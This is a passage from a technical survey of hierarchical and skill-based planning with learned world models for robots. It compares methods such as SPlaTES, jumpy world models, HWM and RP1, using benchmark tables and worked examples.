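|---|---|---|---|
| SPlaTES | Solves it | Quickly learns to lift the block over | Learns long detours |
| TD-MPC2 | Solves it | Keeps pressing the block against the barrier | Reaches only goals that need no real detour |
| DADS with planning | Solves it | Finds the way over late and inconsistently | Reaches only goals that need no real detour |
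| TD-MPC2 with HER | Solves it | Finds the way over in fewer than half of the runs | Does not work |

DADS and HER had the extra help of the reward function and a hand-picked set of important coordinates. But unlike SkiMo, none of these baselines predicts the outcome of a whole skill, so we can't tell from the table how much of SPlaTES's advantage comes from self-correction.

Gürtler and Martius also tried Hierarchical Actor-Critic, a two-level agent without a world model. It failed to learn the original tasks. In an easier maze test, they weakened the robot's motors so that it wouldn't flip over. SPlaTES learned this task, but Hierarchical Actor-Critic's success rate stayed at zero.

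### Distilling SPlaTES into a single-level agent

SPlaTES might win only because its skills explore better and so find the detours. To test this, Gürtler and Martius tried to transfer its behaviour to an ordinary TD-MPC2 agent:

1. Train SPlaTES until it stops improving.
2. Train a TD-MPC2 agent on the experience that SPlaTES has collected, including its successful routes.
3. Switch randomly between the two agents during episodes, so that TD-MPC2 also gets practice throughout the maze.

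With the barrier, the new agent became almost optimal. In the medium maze, it did much worse than SPlaTES, mainly because it failed to reach the goal precisely. In a large maze, it became short-sighted again and got stuck behind obstacles, even though it had good examples to learn from. Exploration therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Gürtler and Martius blame temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains each value estimate to match the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following state. TD-MPC2 performed best with a discount factor of 0.995 per step and worse with higher ones.

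That discount can make a detour unattractive even if all the values are correct. Suppose a robot is stuck five metres from its goal with 1,000 steps left, and its reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. It can stay there, or take a 300-step detour at an average distance of eight metres and then remain at the goal. Without discounting, the total reward is −5,000 for staying and −2,400 for the detour. With a discount of 0.995, and assuming a constant eight metres during the detour, the totals are about −993 and −1,244. The distilled agent may therefore have been short-sighted partly because of its discount, as well as any errors in its values.

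*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) provides independent evidence that such errors matter. It found that they build up over long tasks when each estimate relies on the estimate one step later. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Single-level agents can do well in large mazes. In the benchmark results that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, two single-level agents trained on recordings with TD learning reached 16% and 34% of the goals in a large ant maze. HIQL reached 91% by using a similar value function to choose subgoals as well as actions. But CRL, a single-level agent that learns its values by contrasting states that do and don't follow from each other, reached 83%.

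TD learning is also improving. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) automatically balances one-step targets against targets that follow a recording for several steps, and it outperformed earlier methods on long tasks. So although the distillation test shows a weakness of TD-MPC2 in long mazes, a different single-level agent might have learned the detours from the same data.

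## Jumpy world models: planning over policies that already exist

DADS, SkiMo, OPOSM and SPlaTES all learn their skills together with a world model, which doesn't help someone who already has trained policies and only wants to combine them. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a collection. Each skill is a finished policy for reaching a given state, so the skill vector z is a subgoal. The policies stay frozen, and only the world model is trained. The model is "jumpy" because it skips intermediate states, as SkiMo's does, but the length of each jump is random instead of fixed.

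### A process that halts at random

Suppose a robot in state s takes action a and then follows a policy π, and after every step an imaginary process halts with probability 1 − γ. The successor measure m(x | s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state x when the process halts:

m(x | s, a) = (1 − γ)[P(s₁ = x) + γP(s₂ = x) + γ²P(s₃ = x) + …].

At γ = 0.99, the process runs for 100 steps on average. The robot itself doesn't halt, and nothing about the environment changes.

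The weights in this sum are those of the discounted return, multiplied by 1 − γ. If the reward depends only on the state the robot reaches, the expected reward at the halting time is therefore 1 − γ times the value, which gives

Q(s, a) = E[r(s⁺)]/(1 − γ),

where s⁺ is a state drawn from the successor measure.

For example, suppose a robot reaches its goal on step 51, stays there and earns 1 per step. The probability that the process is still running then is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so 60.5% of the draws of s⁺ are at the goal and the value is 60.5. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the same number. An estimate from a single draw is either 0 or 100, which is right on average but very noisy, so a planner needs to average many draws.

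Unlike SkiMo's planner, a planner using this model doesn't need a separate prediction of the rewards along the way. The successor measure covers every state the robot passes through, so a known reward function is enough. But states drawn from it don't come with a time, so the planner can't tell whether the robot reaches one after 5 steps or 500.

### Learning long predictions from single steps

*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the first neural network that samples states from the successor measure. At γ = 0.99, a one-step model must chain 299 predictions to cover 95% of this distribution, while this network needs one pass.

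The network learns from single recorded steps by bootstrapping, which means that its own predictions form part of its training target:

1. Take a recorded step from state s with action a to state s′. Any policy may have produced it.
2. With weight 1 − γ, train the network to output s′, because the process may halt there.
3. With weight γ, let π pick an action in s′, use an older copy of the network to draw a halting state from there, and train the network to output that state.

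Step 3 uses the policy π only to choose an action, so π never has to run in the environment. But at γ = 0.99, 99% of the target comes from the network's own predictions, so errors that would have built up along an imagined rollout now build up during training. Janner and colleagues concluded that a model can shift this accumulation between training and rollout but can't eliminate it.

How much error builds up depends on how the network generates states. Farebrother and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network turns random noise into a state by moving it a little at a time in learned directions. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) adapted flow matching to bootstrapping, so that the network also copies the older network's directions at the intermediate points. On a task with a simple moving point, the error in the resulting values stayed level as the average horizon grew to 100 steps.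 At that horizon, the error was nearly 10,000 times smaller than with naive versions of the method.

Farebrother and colleagues give their network the subgoal and the discount as extra inputs, so one model covers all the policies and a range of time scales, up to about 250 steps on average. The long ones are the hardest to learn. They therefore added a consistency loss, which builds long predictions partly out of shorter ones. To train the model at γ = 0.995 (200 steps on average) with the help of β = 0.98 (50 steps on average), it works as follows:

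1. Take one recorded step, then draw a halting state from the 50-step prediction.
2. With probability (1 − γ)/(1 − β) = 0.25, accept this state as the final one.
3. Otherwise, continue from it with the 200-step prediction.

Ordinary bootstrapping takes 99.5% of the target from the 200-step prediction. With the consistency loss, this share falls to about 75%, and the more reliable 50-step prediction supplies about 25%. But step 3 starts from a state the model generated, so errors can compound there. Farebrother and colleagues apply the loss to only a quarter of each training batch in mazes, and to a smaller share with a robot arm.

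### Scoring a sequence of policies

A plan is a sequence of subgoals, each with its own policy. Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) introduced a convenient rule for when one policy takes over from another in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*. After every step, the robot switches to the next policy with probability α, and it keeps the last policy once it reaches it. They proved that models of the individual policies are enough to value any such sequence, without further learning. They tested sequences of two policies, drawn from a set of four. Farebrother and colleagues plan with up to 24 policies in a row and let α differ between policies.

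Take two policies with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05. The first policy keeps control for another step only if the process neither halts nor switches, which has a probability of

β = γ(1 − α) = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.

So the first policy's turn ends with a probability of 5.95% per step. Halting accounts for 1 percentage point of this and switching for the other 4.95. The two policies therefore get the weights

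w₁ = 0.01/0.0595 = 0.168 and w₂ = 0.0495/0.0595 = 0.832.

The planner then scores the sequence like this:

1. Draw a state s₁⁺ from the first policy's successor measure, with 0.9405 as the discount.
2. Let the second policy pick an action in s₁⁺, and draw s₂⁺ from its successor measure, with 0.99 as the discount.
3. Compute (0.168 · r(s₁⁺) + 0.832 · r(s₂⁺))/(1 − 0.99).

If s₁⁺ is a doorway with no reward and s₂⁺ is a goal with a reward of 1, the estimate is 83.2. The same draw s₁⁺ can be used for both a halt in step 3 and a switch in step 2, because neither probability depends on where the robot is. For longer sequences, the weight of policy k is (1 − γ)/(1 − βₖ), multiplied by (γ − βᵢ)/(1 − βᵢ) for every earlier policy i.

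At extreme switching probabilities, this method becomes one of two older ones. If α is 1 throughout, each policy contributes exactly one action. Every β before the last policy is then 0, the successor measure becomes the distribution of the next state, and the planner does ordinary MPC over single actions. If the robot switches after its first action and never again, the planner picks that action and one policy to follow for the rest of the episode. This is generalised policy improvement (GPI), which selects among policies without combining them.

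### The planner

Searching over all possible subgoals would be hopeless, so the planner gets its candidates from the model:

1. Start from the current state and draw a chain of future states from the model. In mazes, the predictions follow the policy for the final goal. With the robot arm, they follow the average behaviour in the recordings.
2. Use these states as subgoals. Draw 256 such sequences in mazes or 1,024 with the arm, and sample a first action for each from its first policy.
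3. Score every sequence by the weighted sum, averaged over 256 chains of predictions in mazes or 128 with the arm.
4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, then follow its first policy until it is time to plan again.

In the main experiments, the agent replans after every step. A typical maze plan has five policies, with average horizons of 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 steps, so a chain of five predictions covers about 500 steps. But before each environment step, the planner computes 256 × 256 × 5, or about 330,000, predicted states, each of which takes 20 passes through the network. In its maze, SkiMo needs about a tenth as many predictions to choose a skill that lasts ten steps.

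Planning every five steps saves most of this computation. Planning at every step raised success by about 20% on average, mostly because a few policies failed badly with less frequent planning. Most of the others did about as well either way.

### Five kinds of policy on OGBench

Farebrother and colleagues tested the planner on OGBench with the four-legged ant in three mazes and with a robot arm that rearranges one to four cubes (CUBE-1 to CUBE-4). They trained five kinds of base policy on the benchmark's recordings:

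- GC-BC imitates recorded behaviour that led to the given goal.
- HFBC imitates at two levels. One policy proposes a subgoal 25 to 50 steps ahead, and another heads for it.
- GC-TD3 learns a value function for its own actions.
- GC-1S learns a value function for the recorded actions.
- CRL learns its values by contrasting states.

The table gives success rates for each policy alone and with planning:

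| Task | CRL | GC-1S | GC-BC | GC-TD3 | HFBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 88 → 97% | 56 → 87% | 49 → 85% | 65 → 65% | 94 → 94% |
| Ant, large maze | 84 → 90% | 21 → 61% | 18 → 73% | 23 → 48% | 78 → 92% |
| Ant, giant maze | 16 → 29% | 0 → 2% | 0 → 3% | 0 → 1% | 42 → 79% |
| CUBE-1 | 28 → 86% | 37 → 66% | 90 → 99% | 58 → 91% | 80 → 97% |
| CUBE-2 | 2 → 50% | 10 → 57% | 15 → 97% | 12 → 82% | 76 → 77% |
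| CUBE-3 | 1 → 73% | 1 → 67% | 9 → 92% | 12 → 83% | 64 → 83% |
| CUBE-4 | 0 → 39% | 1 → 60% | 0 → 76% | 0 → 57% | 24 → 67% |

A policy's success on its own is a poor guide to how useful it is in a plan. GC-BC never completed CUBE-4 alone, but with planning it outperformed every other policy on that task. It can evidently move one cube at a time, which is all that planning requires.

The giant maze shows the limits of this approach. With planning, CRL reached only 29% there, and GC-1S, GC-BC and GC-TD3 reached at most 3%. Drawing subgoals from the recorded behaviour instead didn't help these policies. The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but a planner that predicts what its policies will actually do can't find a route if those policies rarely get from one subgoal to the next.

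On the long tasks, averaged over the policies, the planner's success rate was 89% higher in relative terms than GPI's, so combining policies worked better than selecting one. It was 201% higher than the success rate of planning over single actions. The action planner had its own one-step model with the same architecture and training, but it was a fairly weak form of action planning because it only added up the rewards within its horizon and, unlike TD-MPC2, had no value function for what came after.

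Farebrother and colleagues also compared their planner, using HFBC policies, with HIQL and with SHARSA, another method that trains a high-level policy to pick subgoals. On CUBE-4, the planner reached 67%, SHARSA 9% and HIQL 0%. In the giant maze, the planner reached 79%, SHARSA 56% and HIQL 65%. HIQL did slightly better than the planner in the medium maze, with 96% against 94%.

The CUBE-4 result depends heavily on where the subgoals come from. When the planner drew them from the policy for the final goal, as it does in mazes, its success with HFBC fell from 67% to 9%, the same as SHARSA's. In the giant maze, drawing them from the recorded behaviour reduced the planner's success from 79% to 35%. Anyone applying the planner to a new kind of task therefore has to find out which source suits it.

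Some of the gains also come from picking better single actions. When the planner chose only the subgoals and left the first action to chance, CRL's success rate on CUBE-3 was 5% instead of 73%. CRL's actions vary a lot there, and the planner apparently filters out the bad ones at every step. With HFBC in the giant maze, choosing the first action did not help (79% with it and 83% without), so the improvement over 42% must come from the subgoals.

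### Better predictions, same success

Farebrother and colleagues trained each model with and without the consistency loss to see what it contributes. They ran the real policies from 256 state-goal pairs and compared the states the robot visited with the states the model sampled, at an average horizon of 200 steps. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance.

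The consistency loss reduced this error for every policy on every task. For GC-1S in the giant maze, it fell by 28%, from 7.29 to 5.25, and fewer predicted states lay on the far side of walls the ant couldn't cross. But success rates improved by a relative average of only 5%.

| Policy and task | Prediction error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GC-1S, giant maze | 7.29 → 5.25 | 1 → 2% |
| HFBC, giant maze | 3.78 → 3.00 | 81 → 79% |
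| HFBC, CUBE-2 | 2.29 → 1.54 | 84 → 77% |
| CRL, CUBE-4 | 2.41 → 2.34 | 36 → 39% |

GC-1S is a poor test because it fails in the giant maze whatever the model predicts. HFBC is a better test. Its predictions in that maze improved by 21%, but its success stayed about the same. On CUBE-2, its predictions improved by 33%, the largest improvement of all, but its success fell slightly.

Farebrother and colleagues' explanation is that the planner mostly looks 50 to 100 steps ahead with each prediction, and a model trained with the ordinary loss is already accurate enough at that range. This fits the cube tasks, where the longest prediction averages 80 steps. It fits the mazes less well. With most of the policies, the last prediction in a maze plan averages 200 steps, and the weight formula gives that prediction more weight than any other.

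Another likely reason is that the planner only needs to rank its candidates correctly. If the model places the ant two metres too far along every route, all the predictions are wrong but the best route still scores highest. The average distance between predicted and real states doesn't measure whether the errors change which plan scores highest.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that predict latent states on a block-pushing task. Further training made the one-step predictions more accurate, but overall success stayed at about 90%. Success on the harder test cases started at only 80%, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain this.

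Long-range predictions can also be useful before the robot acts, as Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. They train their model with a variant of the consistency loss that takes its shorter-range targets from real recordings. They then train an imitation policy to treat the predicted states as goals, including states that no single recording connects. The policy needs no planner when it acts. In navigation tasks that require joining parts of several recordings, average success rose from 31% to 79%.

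### Skills that stop by themselves

In geometric switching, a random process decides when a skill ends. A real skill usually ends for a reason, such as reaching a doorway, and some skills take much longer than others. Luo and Li (2026), in *Escaping the One-Step Trap*, published in November, model this directly. For a skill that may run for at most h steps, their model predicts five things:

- the latent state Z in which the skill ends;
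- the number of steps D it takes;
- the discounted reward R it collects on the way;
- whether the skill stopped by itself;
- whether the episode ended.

The skill's score is then R + γᴰV(Z), where V is a learned value function, or just R if the episode ended. The last two predictions have to be separate because the planner regains control when a skill ends and can still earn rewards, but no rewards follow the end of an episode.

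Predicting D separately from Z causes a subtle error. In an example from the paper, a skill has an even chance of reaching a doorway in 4 steps, where the value is 1, or of wandering for 64 steps and ending where the value is 0. At γ = 0.99, its true value is 0.5 × 0.99⁴, or 0.480. A model that averages the discount over both outcomes gets 0.743, and multiplying this by the average value of 0.5 gives 0.372. This is too low because the averaged discount penalizes the quick success for the 64 steps of the other outcome. Luo and Li avoid this by predicting the duration and reward from both the starting state and the end state. Their trained network gave 0.480.

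This mistake can't occur in Farebrother and colleagues' model, because the halting probability already includes the discount. But this also means its skills can't end when they reach their subgoals.

Luo and Li trained 319 models of eight types and tested them on four tasks: moving between rooms, stepping on pads in the right order, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and steering an ant through a small maze. Every planner chose among the same eight ready-made skills. The table gives average success over the four tasks:

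| Model | Network evaluations per candidate and decision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole skill, one predicted outcome | 4 | 54.8% |
| Whole skill, random outcomes learned directly from recordings | 64 | 53.3% |
| Luo and Li's version of Farebrother and colleagues' model | 64 | 48.1% |
| One step at a time | 64 | 36.5% |

The simplest whole-skill model performed best and used a sixteenth of the computation. These tasks are nearly deterministic, which favours a model that predicts a single outcome. The third row is a reimplementation with eight fixed skills, so it doesn't test the original planner's ability to propose its own subgoals.

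The choice of skills mattered more than the choice of model. With randomly generated skills, all eight models scored 0% on the pads and in Sokoban. In another test on the pads, Luo and Li kept the average skill duration at about 56 steps and changed only which skills the planner could use. Success was 0% with four skills that only moved in a fixed direction, and rose to about 90% when they added four skills that headed for pads. Long jumps are useful only if they end somewhere that matters for the task, which may also be why planning helped most policies so little in the giant maze.

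Some of the models that learn long jumps by joining two of their own shorter ones made reward errors that grew with the length of the jump. Their reward output had trained only on latent states from real observations, but the planner and the training procedure also used it on predicted states, which looked different. Each doubling of the jump length added the error from the second half to the error from the first. In the worst runs, predicted returns climbed to 485 million, the largest number the output could represent. Luo and Li stopped this by training the reward output on predicted end states as well, and none of the 27 full training runs with this change diverged.

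Luo and Li also found that a model can predict returns more accurately and still lead to fewer solved episodes. They built versions of two tasks with risky shortcuts, where the same skill sometimes succeeds quickly and sometimes leads to a long detour. On these tasks, a model that draws random outcomes predicted returns more accurately than the model with a single outcome (an average error of 0.240 against 0.269). But when the agent ran each chosen skill to its end, it solved 86% of the episodes with the more accurate model and 95% with the less accurate one.

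## Hierarchical latent planning: robots given only a picture of the goal

Most of the planners described so far score plans with a reward function, or with networks that learned from rewards. For a household chore, it is much easier to take a picture of the finished job, such as a cup standing on a shelf, than to write a reward function. Using only the picture, a planner can encode it into a latent state, predict the latent state each plan would reach, and pick the plan whose prediction is closest to the goal. Skill-JEPA scores its plans this way in simulated mazes. On real robot arms, the same score works for short movements but fails when the arm first has to do something that makes the scene look less like the picture.

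### V-JEPA 2-AC: planning with a single model

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the latent features of the hidden parts, not their pixels. Internet video contains no record of actions, so this network can't compare plans. So they froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm that people operated by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between two frames. Given the current features and an action, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the features of the next frame. The recordings include failed attempts, and training used no rewards or task labels.

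The robot then acts like this:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal picture.
2. Use CEM to find the actions that minimise the sum of absolute differences between the predicted features and those of the goal picture.
3. Execute the first action, take a new image and plan again.

Assran and colleagues limited each action to about 13 cm of movement, because larger movements were rare in the recordings. Choosing an action took 16 seconds, even though the planner looked only one action ahead. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, choosing an action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many samples, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

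V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two labs that don't appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a pictured position. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. But for these pick-and-place tasks the robot received two extra pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. It worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final picture for 4. So people had already divided the task into pieces that a planner could manage by looking only a short way ahead. They had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

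### Why pick-and-place needs a detour

Suppose a cup stands 20 cm to the left of the gripper, and the goal picture shows the gripper holding it 30 cm to the right. For simplicity, let the latent distance be the sum of the gripper's and the cup's distances from their places in the picture. At the start, this is 30 + 50 = 80. If the gripper moves straight to its place in the picture without the cup, the distance falls to 50. If it reaches for the cup, the distance rises to 100.

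Fetching the cup gives a better score only after the robot has carried it more than 25 cm. At 13 cm per action, the robot needs two actions to reach the cup, one to grip it and two to carry it far enough. A planner that looks at most four actions ahead will therefore always choose the empty-handed move, and afterwards every step back towards the cup makes the score worse. A planner that looks five actions ahead could find the right plan, but nearly all random sequences of five actions miss the cup.

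### Two models that share a latent space

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, published in April and revised in October, add a second, coarser world model that finds the intermediate target itself. Their method is called HWM. For the Franka arm, the fine model has the design of V-JEPA 2-AC, and both models learn from about 126 hours of robot recordings. The coarse model trains like this:

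1. Take a stretch of a recording that lasts between a third of a second and four seconds, and pick three frames from it, with the middle one chosen at random.
2. Compress all the actions between one chosen frame and the next into a macro-action, a short vector that has four numbers in the robot experiments.
3. Predict the latent state of the next chosen frame from the macro-action and the frames before it.

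Both models use the same encoder, so the fine planner can aim directly at a state that the coarse model predicts. At each decision, HWM searches twice:

1. Search over sequences of macro-actions for one whose predicted outcome is close to the goal picture.
2. Take the first state that the coarse model predicts along the best sequence. This becomes the subgoal.
3. Search over ordinary actions for a sequence that brings the arm close to the subgoal, using the fine model.
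4. Execute the first action, observe the result and start again.

The coarse search could easily select macro-actions that correspond to no real movement. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues store the last 4,096 macro-actions from training. The search starts from their mean and spread, and it limits each dimension to the range that covers the middle 96% of the stored values.

On the Franka arm, each of HWM's searches looks only two steps ahead, though a coarse step covers more time than a fine one. The published settings imply about 98,000 predictions per decision for HWM, compared with 216,000 for the fine planner alone, which looks six actions ahead.

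### Results on a robot arm and in simulation

Every test in this table gives the planner only a picture of the goal. In Push-T, a simulated task, the agent must push a T-shaped block into the pictured position. In the maze, the agent is a point shown to the planner from above.

| Task | Fine planner alone | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, pick and place a cup | 0 of 50 trials | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Franka, pick and place a box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
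| Franka, open or close a drawer | 10 of 35 (29%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Hardest mazes | 44% | 83% |

The robot trials provide less information than their number suggests, because repeats of the same task nearly always had the same outcome. There were ten arrangements per object and seven drawer tasks, each repeated five times. With both the cup and the box, HWM failed all five repeats on two of the ten arrangements. With the fine planner alone, all five repeats had the same outcome in every case. The difference on pick-and-place is too large to be chance, but HWM's 70% success rate means that it could handle about seven of ten arrangements.

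The size of HWM's advantage on the mazes is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the fine planner scored 63% on the hardest mazes, which would reduce HWM's advantage from 39 points to 20. That comparison tested whether a bigger model could replace the hierarchy, and it couldn't. On Push-T, more than doubling the size of the fine model lowered its success rate at 50 steps from 55% to 35%. In the simulated tasks, HWM needed as little as a third of the fine planner's planning computation.

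Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a goal into actions without predicting outcomes. Octo, one of these policies, accepts goal pictures but never succeeded at pick-and-place from the final picture alone. When it also received a hand-made picture of the grasp, it succeeded with 20% of cups and 10% of boxes, while the fine planner reached 80% with the same pictures.

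Two other policies, π₀-FAST-DROID and π₀.₅-DROID, accept goals only as text, which makes the comparison less direct. When told to put the cup on the table, a policy lifted it and put it back in the same place. Zhang and colleagues tried several wordings and finally placed a plate at the destination and asked for the cup to be put on it. These policies also had a wrist camera, which HWM lacked. Their success therefore depended on how well they handled the wording of the request and what they could see, as well as how well they acted. They have no drawer results because Octo had broken the drawer.

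### Lower error or easier search?

HWM may win because its long-range predictions are more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the fine and coarse models on recordings not used in training. To predict up to two seconds ahead, the fine model chained up to 16 predictions, while the coarse model made one. The fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead and the coarse model beyond about one and a half seconds, which is the trade-off the error bounds describe.

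But the robot arm may not have needed a better long-range model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the fine planner a hand-made picture of the grasp as an intermediate target, it succeeded in 80% of trials with both objects, the same rate as HWM with the same pictures. They conclude that the fine model is good enough for the task and that single-level planning causes the failures. The result doesn't quite settle the matter, because an intermediate picture shortens the predictions as well as making the search easier.

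Another of their tests comes closer to separating the effect of compression from that of long jumps. In the mazes, they kept the long jumps but replaced each macro-action with the full list of actions in the jump. The planner still chained just as few predictions but had to search over many more numbers. In the hardest mazes, success fell from 83% to 37%. The coarse model may also have learned less well from the longer inputs, but the size of the drop suggests that compression matters at least as much as long jumps.

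*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tests planning without prediction errors on 16 simulated robot tasks. It replaces the planner's learned world model with the simulator itself and scores plans by the true distances of the hand and objects from the target. The planner always imagined five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when targets were five steps away, but only 41% when they were 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at that distance, so almost none of its failures there came from prediction errors. The target lay beyond the end of the imagined rollouts, and at that range good and bad plans get similar scores.

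They then compared ways around this using the learned model. Replanning towards a picture of the finished task succeeded in 30% of episodes. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of five raised the success rate to 52% with six times as much computation, or to 47% with the same amount as before. Using targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run, raised it to 76%. An untrained model given such targets almost never succeeded, so the planner still needs predictions that are accurate over a few steps.

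With a fixed number of samples, the search can also miss good plans. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a CEM planner the true dynamics on two tasks. Success rose from 66% to 77% on the cube-moving task but didn't improve on the task of moving between two rooms. In 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes, neither search had produced a candidate that reached the goal.

More search doesn't help if the target is too far away, though. In a maze with goals 200 steps away, *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) replaced each goal with a nearby state on a route through recorded images. This raised the success rate from 12% to 85% with the same world model and search. A stronger search aimed at the distant goal succeeded only 9% of the time.

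HWM therefore probably gains more from nearer targets and a smaller search than from its lower error beyond 1.5 seconds. Running it with a perfect simulator at both levels would test this more directly.

### Subgoals that the robot can't reach

A coarse planner can also propose subgoals that the fine planner can't reach. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they varied the size of the macro-actions on the Franka tasks. The coarse plans were often invalid with fewer than four numbers and valid with more than four, but as the size grew, reaching the subgoals increasingly required detours that the fine planner can't find. Four numbers worked best, partly because such a small vector can't describe complicated movements. The pictures decoded from these predictions were blurrier but still showed contact and the direction of movement.

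Other hierarchies have done worse than no hierarchy. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a two-level planner that reached 38.7% on Push-T at 50 steps, while its fine planner alone reached 52.7%. With true future states as subgoals, the fine planner reached 73.3%, so the coarse level was evidently giving it bad subgoals.

He and colleagues replace the coarse world model with a "self-model", which predicts where the fine planner will end up if it pursues a given subgoal. If a cup blocks a drawer, HWM sets an open drawer as the subgoal and pulls against the cup. A self-model trained on such failed attempts predicts that the drawer will stay shut, so the planner looks for a better subgoal and moves the cup first.

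The self-model has to learn this from failures, because demonstrations always arrive at the states they contain. A self-model trained only on demonstrations predicts that the fine planner will reach every subgoal. A plan's score then depends only on its last subgoal, and the hierarchy behaves like the fine planner on its own. He and colleagues therefore let the agent practise for about 10,000 episodes on each set of tasks and train the self-model on the states the agent actually reached. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, the agent succeeded 50.7% of the time. Most of the gain disappeared when they replaced the self-model on the upper level with an ordinary world model. Because it needs this practice, the method doesn't plan zero-shot, unlike HWM.

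### Macro-actions and skills

Unlike a skill, a macro-action has no policy to carry it out. The coarse planner discards the macro-action after using it to predict a state, and the fine planner must then find a way to reach that state.

Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, instead build the world model around a policy that carries out whole skills. They trained the policy by flow matching on 120,000 demonstrations, each of one complete skill, such as moving a block or stacking it on another. The policy turns the current scene and a random "seed" into 256 motor commands, about 13 seconds of movement. It can also take a code or label as an extra input. The world model predicts in one step what the scene will be after the whole skill, and the planner looks for a sequence of skills whose predicted latent state is close to that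 of the goal scene.

They compared several things the planner could pick, on simulated tasks with six blocks that needed between 1 and 14 skills, with 100 tasks at each length:

| What the planner picks | Tasks needing one skill | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One motor command at a time | 1% | 0% |
| A compressed seed | 8% | 0% |
| A code learned from the scenes before and after each skill | 79% | 5% at six skills |
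| A learned code for the block that moves and its destination | 92% | Half to three quarters of the label's success at two to five skills |
| A hand-written label for the skill, block and target | 93–96% | 93–96% up to six skills, then falling |

Much of the label's advantage comes from hand-written rules about which skills are possible, such as a rule that a block can't be moved while another is on top of it. Without those rules, success fell by 10 to 47 points on the shorter tasks. The world model was still essential, since picking valid labels at random never solved a task.

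On the longest tasks, planning again failed because of the search rather than the world model. The planner keeps the 32 partial sequences whose predicted scenes are closest to the goal and extends only those. Taking a tower apart to rebuild it may not bring the scene closer to the goal at first, so the planner drops the correct plan early. For one 14-skill task, the world model gave the best plan a cost of 7 to 20 and random plans about 300, so the planner would have chosen the solution if the search had reached it. Keeping 256 sequences instead of 32 didn't help. But the planner solved another 14-skill task in 87% of trials, because the preparatory moves soon brought the scene closer to the goal. Longer skills therefore move the problem of detours to longer tasks but don't remove it.

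These experiments are easier for the planner than HWM's. Someone has to divide the demonstrations into complete skills, and the main results use the blocks' true positions instead of camera images, although estimating the positions from three cameras lowered the labels' score by only about one point on tasks of up to six skills. The robot also executes all 256 commands without using new observations, so its skills, unlike SPlaTES's, can't correct for a push halfway through.

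### Learning how to improve a plan

Subgoals make a poor score and a weak search less harmful. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (August 2026), Sommer and Schilling instead learn a better score and a better search without changing the world model.

They first prove that accurate prediction doesn't make latent distance a good score. Suppose the robot's latent state is (0, 0), goal A is at (1, 0) and goal B is at (0, 2), so A is closer. Multiplying the first number of every latent state by four, and adjusting the world model to match, leaves its predictions exactly as accurate but moves A to (4, 0), so B is now closer. Training for prediction alone doesn't favor either version.

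The two-room task shows the practical effect, because two points on either side of a wall can have similar latent states even though the route between them is long. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), planning with one model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of those 100 steps away, and the paper traces the drop to the score rather than to prediction. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), planning with the two most accurate of three such models did worse than random actions on the more distant goals.

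Sommer and Schilling therefore train a critic on recordings to estimate how many steps separate any state from any goal. Their planner, RP1, then improves a plan in eight rounds:

1. Start with a plan in which every action is zero.
2. Imagine the plan with the world model and let the critic estimate the steps remaining at its end.
3. Compute the gradient, which describes how a small change to each action would change that estimate.
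4. Give the plan, the estimate and the gradient to a small network, which outputs a change to the whole plan. Then repeat from step 2.

Training on recorded start and goal states adjusts the network so that its final plans have low estimates. The network never receives the current state or the goal directly, so it can't memorise which action suits which situation and has to learn how to improve plans in general. Each decision takes nine imagined rollouts, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

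The table shows success rates with one of the two world models they tested. The middle columns use the same search with different scores, so the effect of the critic can be told apart from that of the learned search:

| Task | CEM with latent distance | CEM with the critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13% | 73% | 99% |
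| Two-link arm, strict tolerance | 80% | 63% | 95% |
| Moving a cube, goal 25 steps away | 74% | 80% | 93% |
| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58% | 78% | 85% |

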